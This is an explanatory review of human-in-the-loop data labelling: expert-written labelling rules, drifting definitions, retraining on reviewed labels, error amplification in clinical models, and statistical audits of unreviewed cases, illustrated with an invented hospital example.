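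Yuan and colleagues tested ReflectAgent, a related part of the system that compares the model's labels with an expert's existing labels and proposes rules based on the mistakes. They did not test the comments with users. Two trained coders had independently labelled about 330 messages that people sent to AI-companion chatbots for how much the writers revealed about themselves. The table shows how often the model's labels matched each coder's on messages held back for testing.

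| Question | Coder A, before and after | Coder B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Level of disclosure | 68.1% → 70.0% | 61.7% → 76.6% |
| Disclosure as confession | 52.6% → 82.0% | 49.6% → 50.1% |
| Depth of disclosure | 61.0% → 58.7% | 58.2% → 61.2% |
| Intimacy | 52.2% → 75.5% | 54.9% → 66.0% |
| Average | 58.5% → 71.5% | 56.1% → 63.5% |

The rules came from only about 20 to 50 labelled messages per question, although the system used a larger set to choose between versions of the prompt. Two existing methods for improving prompts did slightly better for coder A, averaging about 74%. ReflectAgent's advantage is that it produces a list of rules an expert can read and edit.

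Two coders agreed on the intimacy of only 34.8% of messages, so Yuan and colleagues tuned one prompt to each coder and tested both prompts on the same 35 messages. The prompt tuned to coder A matched A's labels 75.2% of the time and B's 41.0%. The one tuned to B matched B's labels 71.4% of the time and A's 51.4%. Each prompt's new rules had captured one coder's reading of the codebook. A hospital that turned one radiologist's comments into rules could likewise impose her reading on every scan, so it should settle disagreements between radiologists before it writes the rules.

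More capable models still needed this information. Without the new rules, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with coder A's labels for intimacy less often than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did. With the rules, all three reached 73–78% agreement. The missing information was probably how coder A used the word "intimate", which general ability would not supply.

### Editing the rules directly: HEPHA

An expert who approves a CALICO prompt still can't be sure how the language model will interpret it. *HEPHA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an image-labelling tool whose rules leave no room for interpretation. An existing vision model first lists what each image contains, such as objects, colours or measured areas. The user labels a few images, and an algorithm builds a rule for each category by repeatedly adding the condition that best separates its examples from the rest. The software then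 applies the rules to every unlabelled image.

One rule in HEPHA identifies a bird as a prothonotary warbler if it has a yellow breast and a yellow crown, or if it has grey wings and no stripes on its breast. The user can drag conditions in and out of the rule and preview the effect on all the images. The user can also lock a part of the rule so that the algorithm keeps it on the next run, or ban a part so that the algorithm doesn't propose it again. Users who would rather not edit rules can label more images instead, and HEPHA suggests images that fit several rules or none.

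Experts can find weak rules more easily when they can read them. *Rapid Image Labeling via Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, gives a rule that labels an eye as having glaucoma if a measured area exceeds 0.3089. An ophthalmologist would probably suspect that such a precise limit came from the particular images in the sample. However, she can only write rules about features the vision model detects, so if it doesn't detect fine lines at the edge of a shadow, her rules can't include them.

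Sixteen people tested HEPHA against a version without rule editing and against ResNet18, a standard neural network that they could improve only by labelling more images. Two tasks were specialised (telling apart four species of warbler and recognising glaucoma) and two were everyday (recognising occupations and rooms). Each person did three of the four tasks and had up to 20 minutes for each.

With HEPHA, participants reached over 87% accuracy on the specialised tasks and over 91% on the everyday ones, about nine percentage points higher than without rule editing. Participants could stop once they passed 60%, and on the specialised tasks those who could edit rules spent five or six minutes longer, so some of the gain may reflect the extra time.

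HEPHA's lead of about 42 points over the neural network on the specialised tasks is less informative, because the network had learned almost nothing from so few images. The lead implies that the network averaged roughly 45%, while always choosing the most common label would have scored about 44%.

None of the participants were bird or eye specialists. They learned the distinguishing features from a tutorial, so somebody had already put the expertise into words. The experiment shows that people can turn stated knowledge into useful rules, but it doesn't show whether an ophthalmologist could do the same with what she has learned from examining thousands of eyes.

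### Why definitions change during labelling

Written rules are harder to manage because specialists don't fully know their definitions before they start labelling. The hospital had no rule about stable shadows until the question came up with scan 412. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) use the term "concept evolution" for the way a person's idea of a category changes as they label, which makes their labels inconsistent.

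*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports an experiment in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, so about 37 pages changed label. For six of the nine, significantly more pages moved one way between categories than the other. Careless slips should go both ways about equally, so this suggests that these experts' definitions of the categories had shifted.

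As a remedy, Kulesza and colleagues tested structured labelling, which lets people sort cases into named groups within each category. Someone collecting pages about cats might put pages about lions in their own group under "not cat". If she later decides that lions count, she can move the whole group at once. People using this method revised their labels more often and were more consistent. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) used crowd workers to produce similar reusable structures. This cost more at the start, but people could then change a category's boundary without collecting new data.

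Definitions can also shift in response to a model's output. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners experienced with language models write criteria for judging a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Several wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and some changed earlier grades.

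Participants also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by rejecting any output in which one of the extracted names was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names were proper nouns. Adding a criterion for an unforeseen mistake improves the codebook, but relaxing "all" to "most" because the model often fails the criterion looks more like anchoring, except that the reviewer's standard shifts towards the model's output rather than just one label.

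*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that domain experts also refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, and asks whether they had changed their minds or were just reacting to those particular examples. A hospital could check by asking a radiologist who has not seen the model's output whether the new rule makes sense. The hospital should at least record the change. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a documentation checklist for language models that act as judges, includes questions about whether the team changed its criteria after tuning and how it decided to stop.

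Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would let people settle their criteria. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep testing the law. If they are right, a team can't wait for a finished codebook before it starts labelling, and it needs a safe way to change the codebook as it works.

### One new rule and 30 outdated labels

Suppose the invented hospital adds a rule to its codebook that says to label a lung shadow "no disease" if a scan at least two years older shows it at the same size. The 1,000 scans in the original example have reference labels under version 1 of the codebook, and 200 of them are labelled "disease". The new rule can only remove disease labels, so nobody has to reopen the other 800 scans.

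Software finds an old enough scan for 50 of the 200, and a radiologist compares each pair. In 30 pairs the shadow has not changed, so she relabels the newer scan "no disease". In 15 the shadow has grown or is new, and the label stays. The other five older scans are too blurred to compare, so those labels stay for now, with a note that they need a second opinion. If engineers had switched the label wherever an older scan existed, they would have marked 15 patients with new or growing shadows as healthy.

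The 30 old labels were correct under version 1 but are wrong under version 2. Suppose the old classifier flagged all 30 scans, and engineers then train a new one that receives both the old and the new scan. The new classifier leaves those 30 unflagged and otherwise gives the same answers as the old one.

| Classifier | Codebook behind the reference labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Version 1 | 69% | 90% |
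| Old | Version 2 | 58% | 88% |
| New | Version 1 | 65% | 75% |
| New | Version 2 | 65% | 88% |

When scored against the old labels, the new classifier appears to miss 30 more cases of disease, and its recall falls from 90% to 75%. An engineer who saw only those numbers would probably reject it. Comparing the old classifier's original scores with the new one's version 2 scores is also misleading, because precision seems to fall from 69% to 65%. When both classifiers are scored on version 2, precision rises from 58% to 65% and recall stays the same.

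The hospital can make this comparison only if it knows which version of the codebook each label follows. It should store the version with every label and keep the old label when a radiologist replaces it. It also needs to record who approved the rule and why, and which label versions it used to train and test each classifier. A link from each scan to the patient's earlier ones saves the radiologist from searching all 200 records.

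The training data need the same relabelling. Otherwise the classifier learns from stable shadows labelled "disease" in old cases and "no disease" in new ones. CALICO ties guidance to a codebook version, which keeps advice about an old definition separate from advice about the new one, but somebody still has to reopen the affected cases.

Outdated labels can even block a better definition. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system based partly on interviews with five content-moderation experts, who refined their definitions by studying borderline images. The system shows the user a batch of images that share one ambiguity, such as salads with creamy dressing for the category "healthy food". The user labels them and comments, and a language model drafts several revised definitions. The system keeps the draft with the highest F1 against all the user's labels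 so far, including any that are now outdated.

This check guards against a revision that fixes errors in one batch but causes new ones in earlier batches. But some earlier labels may predate the user's change of mind. In the hospital example, a draft containing the new rule would have 30 extra errors when scored against the version 1 labels, and might score worse than a draft without the rule. The user should revise the old labels before the system compares the drafts.

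Nine people with no professional moderation experience tried the system, each for one category. Compared with a classifier that had only a short initial description, it raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.59 for images promising unrealistic rewards for online entertainment, and from 0.48 to 0.58 for healthy food. When participants searched for borderline images and revised the definition themselves, F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.51 on the first category and fell from 0.82 to 0.79 on the second. The comparison between the two methods is weak because each group had only four or five people and the starting scores were so different. The system's final F1 scores, both below 0.6, show that the definitions still missed much of the users' judgement after about 45 minutes of work.

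### Whether rules use expertise better than labels

The best argument for writing rules is that one explanation can cover many cases. In the hospital example, a single explanation changed 30 labels. Another radiologist can also read the rule and object to it, which she can't do with a pattern a classifier has learned from thousands of labels.

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for people with no programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments on videos about gun policy. The 37 participants first labelled 100 comments according to their own preferences, to serve as a test. They then spent 15 minutes on each method: labelling examples chosen by uncertainty sampling, writing keyword rules, and describing unwanted comments in a prompt for GPT-4.

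Accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods. Prompts had the highest F1, 0.14 above labelling and 0.11 above keyword rules, because they caught more of the unwanted comments. Participants also reviewed fewer comments with prompts, an average of 53, compared with 133 for labelling and 127 for rules. However, the prompts used GPT-4, which had already learned a lot about insults and threats, while labelling used a much simpler classifier. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of describing a preference from the benefit of a more capable model.

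The prompts reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average and then hardly improved. Participants had trouble explaining finer distinctions, such as between a threat and an innocent use of the word "shoot", and many resorted to pasting examples into their prompts. They found labelling easiest when they had a feeling about what they disliked but no clear definition. Overall, participants showed no significant preference for any method.

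Those participants were mostly undergraduates expressing personal taste, but specialists have the same difficulty with know-how that they can't easily put into words. A radiologist may recognise a worrying shadow before she can say what worries her. If she has to give a reason for every override, she may give one that sounds plausible but played little part in her decision, and the system will apply it to other scans.

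A specialist's sincere reason for a correction can still lead to a rule that is too broad. Some slow-growing lung tumours appear as hazy patches that barely change in two years, so the hospital's new rule would label some of them "no disease". Unlike a wrong label, which directly affects one scan, a wrong rule affects every scan that fits it. Before adopting a rule, the hospital could look for exceptions by having a radiologist check a sample of the cases the rule would change, including some that look different from the case that prompted it.

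The software may also write a rule that doesn't match what the expert meant. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. The software wrote the same check for both, a search for the # character, which matched only the second participant's intention. The first participant clarified the criterion only after grading several outputs.

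A radiologist who approves a marked-up prompt faces the same risk. The guidance "label stable shadows 'no disease'" reads well, and she may not notice that it omits the two-year minimum. She would be more likely to notice if the screen also listed the scans whose labels would change, as HEPHA's preview does for images, because two scans taken a month apart would stand out.

HEPHA's participants often edited the rules first, locked the parts they trusted when accuracy stopped improving, and then labelled more images so that the algorithm could find what they had missed. A specialist could similarly write a rule where she can explain her decision and give only a label where she can't. Neither HEPHA's experiment nor the one on YouTube comments tested this with specialists in their own field, so it is unclear how much of their expertise they could write as rules.

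## Retraining the classifier on reviewed labels

Retraining applies a specialist's decisions to cases she will never see. It also spreads the mistakes she accepted, so retraining can make the classifier better or worse.

### Fewer outlines to draw by hand

Some of the best-documented gains come from segmentation, the task of outlining each object in an image. A segmentation model is a classifier that labels every pixel, for example as part of a cell or not. TissueNet, a large dataset of tissue images from 2021, came from a loop in which crowd workers corrected a model's outlines over two person-years. Naming the cells needed more expertise than outlining them. *Generalized cell phenotyping for spatial proteomics with language-informed vision models* describes a loop for an expanded version of TissueNet, in which experts supplied cell types where no good labels existed.

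In *Cellpose 2.0*, Pachitariu and Stringer (2022) describe a loop that one biologist can run. A pretrained model outlines the cells in an image, and the biologist fixes its mistakes and draws any cells it missed. The model then retrains in under a minute and outlines the next image. In one test, the annotator had to draw 52 of the 127 cells in the first image by hand, but only 18 of the 293 in the fifth. In another, five images took 167 hand-drawn outlines, compared with 663 when the same person worked without the loop. The resulting models agreed with the annotator almost as closely as the annotator's own second attempt did.

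A single annotator did all of this work, including the test images, so high accuracy means the model learned one person's way of outlining cells. Pachitariu and Stringer wanted this because they had found that large datasets followed different but equally valid conventions, such as whether to outline a nucleus with no visible cell body around it. The counts leave out the time spent checking outlines that needed no change. The annotator also noticed that the model's remaining mistakes became more subjective with each round and often involved unclear parts of the image, so the corrections probably didn't get easier as they became fewer.

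### How far SAM 3 replaced human checks

Meta has run the largest loops of this kind, for models that outline objects in photographs and video. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which professional annotators outlined objects with the model's help. Over six retrainings, the average time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14. The annotators then received images in which the software had already filled in the outlines it was confident about, and the average time rose back to 34 seconds because the remaining objects were harder. In the last stage, the model outlined 1.1 billion objects without annotators.

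*SAM 2* (2024) reports that annotation time for video fell from 37.8 seconds per frame to 4.5. At first, annotators outlined objects from scratch in every frame, so much of the saving may have come from software that carries an outline from one frame to the next, not from retraining.

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, automated much of the checking. SAM 3 finds every object that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". Its labelling loop has three tasks. One annotator accepts or rejects each proposed outline, another checks whether any matching object is missing, and a third corrects the images that fail this check. People did all three tasks for the first 4.3 million pairs of images and phrases. Carion and colleagues then used the annotators' decisions to train "AI verifiers", language models that take over the two checking tasks.

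To compare the verifiers with people, the researchers held back one annotator's answer on each test item and used the majority of the other annotators' answers as the reference label.

| Check | Human accuracy | AI verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is this outline good? | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Is any matching object missing? | 81.8% | 81.1% |

The verifiers agreed with the consensus about as well as an individual annotator did, but this agreement doesn't show that the consensus was right. Without further training, they could usually judge outlines on new subject matter as well as people could. They were worse at detecting missing objects until they were trained on a few thousand examples of the new material.

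Carion and colleagues also timed the work on food and drink, a subject they had not trained SAM 3 or the verifiers on. The table gives seconds of human time for each image and phrase.

| Method | Object present | Object absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person draws all outlines | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| Person starts from the model's outlines | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| Three tasks, all done by people | 207 | 30 | 50 |
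| Three tasks, with AI verifiers checking | 152 | 6 | 23 |

Showing people the model's outlines saved almost no time by itself. Dividing the work into three tasks saved 36 seconds on average, and adding the verifiers saved another 27 seconds. About three-quarters of the verifiers' saving came from phrases that matched nothing in the image, which made up 88.5% of all phrases. When the object was present, people still spent two and a half minutes, mostly on corrections.

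People also kept checking video, where starting from the model's outlines took annotators 40% longer than starting from scratch but produced 9% more outlines.

Meta also produced 1.4 billion outlines with no human involvement. In a test on food images, training on labels checked only by the AI verifiers eventually worked about as well as training on labels that people had checked and corrected, when the training data also included an equal amount of earlier, high-quality data. Without that earlier data, the gap between the two was larger, mainly because nobody had added the objects that the model missed.

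The final training of the verifiers used around 10 million human-labelled examples, far more than a hospital's radiologists could supply. Carion and colleagues also say that SAM 3 performs poorly on specialised concepts it was not trained on, such as medical terms.

### What the time savings leave out

Recent medical papers also report large time savings. *SurgSLOT* (2025) describes a loop for surgical videos that retrained its model when annotators had completed 10%, 30% and 60% of the frames. The annotators produced 3 outlines a minute by hand and 26 with the model's help.

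Sporring (2026) reviews many such results in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* and finds that they often measure only part of the work. In XpertLoop, a 2026 system in which experts correct a model's outlines of organs and tumours, correction cut the time by up to 90.3% for kidneys but only 48.2% for tumours. Each timing came from one annotator. The estimated saving was $5.63 per tumour examination, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of $7.26 to a saving of $26.09.

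Time savings measured late in the process also leave out the work that trained the model. In another study in the review, a physician outlined 933 hearts while a model learned from the corrections. The last ten took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 by hand, but a hospital with 50 hearts to outline can't judge from this whether the loop is worth starting. In a different comparison, two annotators had the same amount of time either to correct a model's mistakes or to label whole images, and the resulting models did not differ significantly.

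Good labels on the current images do not guarantee a good model for the next ones. Sporring describes five annotators who outlined lab-grown miniature organs equally fast with two tools. The tool that produced slightly less accurate outlines (0.72 against 0.76) led to the better model on new images (0.51 against 0.42).

### How errors enter the training labels

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) analyses error amplification, the decline in a model's performance when its mistakes become labels for its own retraining. The main example is an intensive-care model that predicts whether a patient will die within 48 hours. If it wrongly predicts death, doctors may move the patient to palliative care, and the patient may die as a result. The hospital's records then appear to confirm the prediction.

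Write y for the label a case would have had without the model's influence and ŷ for the label in the records, with 1 for death (or disease) and 0 for survival (or no disease). The corruption rule is:

- If y = 1, the record is correct, so ŷ = 1.
- If y = 0 and the model predicts 0, the record is correct, so ŷ = 0.
- If y = 0 but the model predicts 1, the false alarm becomes the recorded label with probability p. Otherwise ŷ = 0.

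Let γ be the false-positive rate and N the number of cases whose true label is 0. The model raises γN false alarms, and a share p of them enters the records, so

expected wrong labels = pγN

In the invented hospital, N is 800, γ is 0.10, and the radiologist accepts half of the false alarms, so p is 0.5. The number of wrong labels is therefore 800 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 40.

Retraining then strengthens these mistakes. Suppose a healthy scan scores 0.51, just above the threshold of 0.50, and the radiologist accepts the label "disease". The training algorithm treats 1 as the correct answer and adjusts the classifier to raise the scan's score. The scores of similar healthy scans may also rise, and some that used to score 0.48 may now cross the threshold.

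Under the rule, only false alarms corrupt the records. The same analysis works if only misses do, but Adam and colleagues didn't simulate both at once. The invented hospital has both kinds of error, because it records all unflagged scans as healthy. Its 20 missed cases of disease bring the total to 60 wrong labels in 1,000.

### Simulations on intensive-care records

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) found in an earlier simulation that the false-positive rate grew uncontrollably with repeated updates if clinicians always adopted the model's prediction. The 2022 simulations used about 31,000 records from a Boston intensive-care unit. The researchers trained the first models on records from 1996 to 1998. Each year they changed labels according to the rule, retrained the models and tested them on the following year's patients.

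The main analysis sets p to 1, so every false alarm becomes a label and nobody corrects anything. This is a deliberate worst case, and the decline should be slower at a hospital whose radiologists catch some false alarms.

The threshold with the best initial F1 had a false-positive rate of 0.19. The researchers suggest setting a minimum acceptable level of performance and choosing the threshold that meets it with the fewest false positives. This lowered the rate to 0.09 and raised the average AUC after 2002. In the larger of two neural networks, F1 also ended up higher than with the threshold chosen to maximise it.

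Correcting labels limited deterioration more than using a stricter threshold did. One model had a false-positive rate of 0.20, but only half of its false alarms became labels because the rest were corrected. Another had a stricter threshold and a false-positive rate of 0.10, and all its false alarms became labels. About the same number of wrong labels entered the first update for each model, yet the model with corrected labels deteriorated considerably less.

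The difference was in which mistakes remained. A stricter threshold removes false alarms that scored just above the old threshold but keeps the most confident mistakes. The simulated corrections were random, so they also removed some confident mistakes. A radiologist doesn't correct at random, and if she mostly rejects doubtful flags and accepts convincing ones, her corrections will work more like a stricter threshold, so the hospital will benefit less than the simulation suggests.

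Larger models were more vulnerable to corrupted labels. With a false-positive rate of 0.20, the largest neural network's performance declined much faster than that of logistic regression, a simple model that has too few parameters to fit many individual wrong labels. Without corrupted labels, the network eventually did better than logistic regression. Standard methods for preventing a network from fitting its training data too closely also slowed the decline.

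Keeping old data also helped. Suppose the invented hospital starts with 1,000 correct blind labels, and each new batch of 1,000 contains 60 wrong ones. If it trains on everything, 3% of its labels are wrong after one batch and 4.8% after four. If it trains only on the latest 1,000 scans, 6% are wrong after the first batch. This assumes that later batches are no worse than the first. In the simulations, frequent updates did extra harm only when the researchers dropped old data.

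### A second round at the invented hospital

In the first round, the radiologist accepted 40 of the 80 false alarms, which made the classifier look better on the reviewed labels than it was. Engineers now retrain the classifier on those labels and run it on another 1,000 scans, 200 of which again show disease.

If retraining goes well, the classifier reproduces the labels it was given. It stops raising the kinds of false alarm the radiologist rejected, keeps raising the kinds she accepted and still misses 20 cases. If retraining goes badly, it extends the accepted mistakes to similar scans and learns to miss more disease. Suppose the radiologist then accepts 60% of the false alarms, because many now have higher scores.

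| | Round 1 | Round 2, good case | Round 2, bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased scans flagged | 180 | 180 | 170 |
| False alarms | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| False alarms accepted | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Precision on the loop's labels | 85% | 91% | 85% |
| True precision | 69% | 82% | 63% |
| Recall on the loop's labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True recall | 90% | 90% | 85% |

Even careless review can help. In the good case, the radiologist accepts half of the false alarms each time, yet precision rises from 69% to 82%. Her corrections still can't improve recall.

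In the bad case, the classifier gets worse on both measures, but the loop's own figures don't change, including the number of overrides, which stays at 40 in each round. A manager who had only these records would conclude that the classifier was stable. As long as the hospital records every unflagged scan as healthy, recall on the loop's labels will be 100%, however many cases the classifier misses.

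### When feedback stays stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, show that under some conditions errors stop growing. In each round of their setup, people label m new cases, the current model labels k others, and the next model trains on all the labels so far. They measure how far an average of the model's labels, such as the share of images labelled "dog", drifts from its true value.

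Suppose each model's average differs from the average in its training labels by at most δ. If earlier models have drifted from the truth by B, and in the long run they supply a share k / (m + k) of the labels, then the training labels are off by kB / (m + k). The next model adds at most δ to this. The drift therefore stops growing when

B = δ + kB / (m + k)

which gives

B = δ(m + k) / m

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the drift never exceeds this limit, provided δ doesn't grow as the dataset does. The limit is 2δ if half of the new labels come from people and 5δ if a fifth do, but there is no limit if none do.

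In one experiment, half the images showed dogs. The share labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied 50%. Overall accuracy improved because the dataset was growing.

Photographs of people doing things such as cooking gave a very different result. In a group of activities for which about 70% of the true labels were female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time when 80% of the labels came from models, and 95% of the time when 50% did. Fresh human labels did little to prevent this increase because each new model exaggerated the pattern in its training data.

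Taori and Hashimoto explain this kind of exaggeration with photographs of healthcare workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, whom nobody could tell apart by sight. A classifier that picks the more likely label calls all of them nurses. Assigning labels at random in the right proportions would keep the share of nurses stable on average, but the labels would be right only 56% of the time instead of 67%. A hospital would rarely accept that loss of accuracy for individual patients.

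The limit also applies only to averages. If the hospital's classifier missed 20 diseased scans and raised 20 false alarms, the share of scans labelled "disease" would be right, but 40 patients would have the wrong label. The human labels also have to be independent of the model and typical of all the cases, and a radiologist's accepted flags meet neither condition.

### When a correct alert looks like a mistake

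After deployment, a model's correct predictions can also corrupt the data used to retrain it. CHARTwatch, an early-warning system on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, predicts which patients will deteriorate. If doctors respond to an alert and prevent the deterioration, the records show an alert followed by no bad outcome, which looks like a false alarm. Retraining on such records teaches the model to give fewer warnings about patients like those it helped. Adam and colleagues exclude this effect from their definition of error amplification, which covers only wrong predictions.

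*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues) reports surveys and chart reviews for 100 consecutive alerts, followed by retraining simulations. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and whether they agreed was associated with what they did next. In the simulated scenario closest to CHARTwatch's observed performance, the model alerts doctors to 70% of the patients who would otherwise have a bad outcome, and the alert prevents that outcome in 10% of those. Seven in every 100 such patients would therefore have a misleading record, because it would show a good outcome that depended on the alert.

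Each retraining did little damage, changing AUC by less than 2%, but the damage accumulated over repeated retrainings. Colacci and colleagues suggest removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome from the training data. That may help, but it also removes the genuine false alarms, which the model needs to learn to raise fewer of them.

A radiologist's reading does not change what a scan shows, so the invented hospital avoids this problem as long as its labels describe the scan. The hospital would face the problem if it used patients' later health as the reference label, because treatment would have changed the outcome for some of them.

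### When an update makes experience misleading

Specialists who work with a classifier learn where it tends to go wrong and check those cases more closely. An update can make that knowledge out of date without anyone telling them.

Suppose the radiologist knows that the classifier confuses old scars with disease. She examines possible scars carefully and catches 90% of the errors there, but only 30% of errors elsewhere. On 100 flagged scans, the old version of the classifier makes 20 errors, all on scars. She catches 18, leaving two. The new version makes 10 errors, all on blood vessels that look like small tumours. She catches three, leaving seven. The classifier now makes half as many errors, but the final labels contain more than three times as many, and all seven go into the next round of training.

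This example is invented, but the clinicians Levy and colleagues tested also tended to overlook gaps they had no reason to expect. Sporring cites a study of image annotation in which later rounds of correction took longer, probably because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find. A specialist who expects a better model to need less attention may review faster in later rounds, when she should be taking more time.

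Users' adaptation can also feed back into the model. In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues analyse a simplified theoretical model in which users adapt their behaviour to an AI system, which then retrains on that behaviour. They find that this can go wrong in two distinct ways even if the users and the system have the same goals.

A hospital can reduce the surprise by running both versions on the same scans and showing radiologists the scans that the two versions label differently. In the example, they would see a group of blood vessels with new "disease" labels. Overall accuracy would show only that the new version was better. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that every update have a documented version, a person responsible for approving it, an audit trail and a plan for returning to the previous version. It also treats retraining as an option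 after an investigation of a drop in performance, not as an automatic response. If a change of scanner caused the drop, a different fix might be needed.

Never updating a classifier is also risky. The same review cites a study in which performance declined over time for 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields.

### Choosing which labels to train on

The most direct remedy for error amplification is to leave out labels that the model may have influenced. In the intensive-care simulations, the best method was to drop every case that the model had predicted as positive. Enough positive examples remained because the model failed to predict some deaths.

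The same remedy would fail at the invented hospital. Dropping the 260 flagged scans would leave 740 scans, all labelled "no disease", 20 of them wrongly. The new training data would have no positive labels, and the radiologist's 40 corrections would be lost. The method works only when positive labels can come from a source other than the model's flags.

Individual wrong labels are hard to find. Adam and colleagues tried three methods on income and credit-risk data. On the credit data, none found the labels the model had corrupted any better than chance. Random labelling mistakes often stand out from similar cases, but these labels are wrong because the cases already looked positive to the model.

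Down-weighting training cases is less drastic than excluding them. One method in the simulations compares each case with a small set of trusted labels and reduces the influence of cases that pull the model in a different direction from those labels. This method slowed the decline, but when there was no error amplification, it did worse than ordinary training because it also held back useful learning.

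To exclude or down-weight labels, the hospital has to know where they came from. It should be able to fill in the first two columns of this table from its records of the first 1,000 scans, but it cannot observe what belongs in the third.

| Source of the label | Scans | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist accepted the flag | 220 | 40 |
| Radiologist overrode the flag | 40 | 0 |
| Nobody reviewed the scan | 740 | 20 |

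Many systems would store all 1,000 as "reviewed data". If each label's source is recorded, engineers can give the accepted flags less weight than blind labels, but they can't separate the 40 wrong flags from the 180 right ones, because both groups have the same source. More detail would help, such as the model's version and score and whether the radiologist saw the suggestion before she decided.

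Adam and colleagues recommend collecting blind labels for a random share of patients by recording a clinician's opinion before the prediction appears and again immediately afterwards. The blind labels help measure the model's influence. They also give the next model some training data that its predecessor did not affect, and such data limits the drift in Taori and Hashimoto's analysis.

The extra work is modest. If the hospital chose 100 of its 1,000 scans at random for blind labelling, about 26 would be flagged scans that the radiologist would read anyway. The other 74 would add 28% to the 260 scans she usually reads. The hospital should use some of the blind labels for training and keep the rest for audits.

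## Auditing labels that no specialist has checked

Of the invented hospital's 1,000 scans, 740 keep the label "no disease" without review, and 20 of those labels are wrong. The missed cases all have scores below 0.10, so specialists who review the most uncertain scans first would reach them last. In a random sample of the unflagged scans, every missed case has the same chance of being included, whatever its score.

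### Checking 100 of the 740 unflagged scans

If a radiologist reads 100 of the 740 unflagged scans at random, she reads an average of 20 × 100 / 740, or 2.7, of the missed cases. The chance that her sample contains none of them is

(640/740) × (639/739) × … × (621/721) ≈ 0.05

An audit that finds no missed cases therefore limits how many there could be, but doesn't prove there are none. If there were 21 or more, the chance of finding none would be below 5%, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that there are at most 20. If the radiologists have also correctly identified the 180 diseased scans among the flagged ones, recall is at least 180 / 200, or 90%.

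Finding three missed cases is more likely. The best estimate is then about 22 missed cases in total, but there could be as many as 53 at the same level of confidence, which would lower recall to 180 / 233, or 77%.

Reviewing more flagged scans cannot replace reviewing unflagged ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, with an argument that also applies to hospitals. Two hospitals could have identical reviews of the same 260 flagged scans, while 20 of the 740 unflagged scans show disease at one hospital and all 740 do at the other. Any method that uses only the review records must give both hospitals the same upper limit on missed cases, and that limit has to be 740 to be correct for the second hospital. Nobody would expect all 740 patients to be ill, but that expectation comes from outside the records, perhaps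 from how the classifier did on earlier patients, and it may be out of date.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also show that choosing scans more cleverly can save only a limited amount of work. An audit that assumes nothing about where the misses are has to check roughly N / m scans on average to rule out m or more missed cases among N unflagged scans, even when there are no misses. A simple random audit needs about 3N / m for 95% confidence. To rule out 21 or more missed cases, the hospital would need to check at least about 35 scans, and a random sample takes 100. With ten times as many unflagged scans and the same limit of 20 missed cases, it would have to check about ten times as many.

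### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have the same problem when they stop reading partway through a ranked collection of documents. They often draw a random sample from the unread documents to estimate elusion, the share that is relevant. The hospital's equivalent is 20 / 740, or 2.7%. In a common version of the test, called "accept on zero", the review ends if the sample contains no relevant documents. This is strict even with small samples. At the hospital, a classifier that missed only five cases would fail an audit of 100 scans about half the time.

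Low elusion can also hide poor recall. If 0.25% of a collection is relevant, a review that found nothing would have an elusion of only 0.25%. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, a size large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that saying "a random sample of size 2,400" would be more direct than talking about margins of error.

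Suppose lawyers have found 1,250 relevant documents, a million documents remain unread, and a sample of 2,399 of them contains nothing relevant. Elusion, the share of unread documents that are relevant, could still be 0.125%, which would mean about 1,250 more relevant documents and a recall of only 50%.

Repeating an audit until the classifier passes makes the result less reliable, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes teams that add a failed sample to the training data, continue the review and test again until they pass. If the hospital's classifier missed 20 cases in every batch, it would pass any one audit about 5% of the time but have roughly a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

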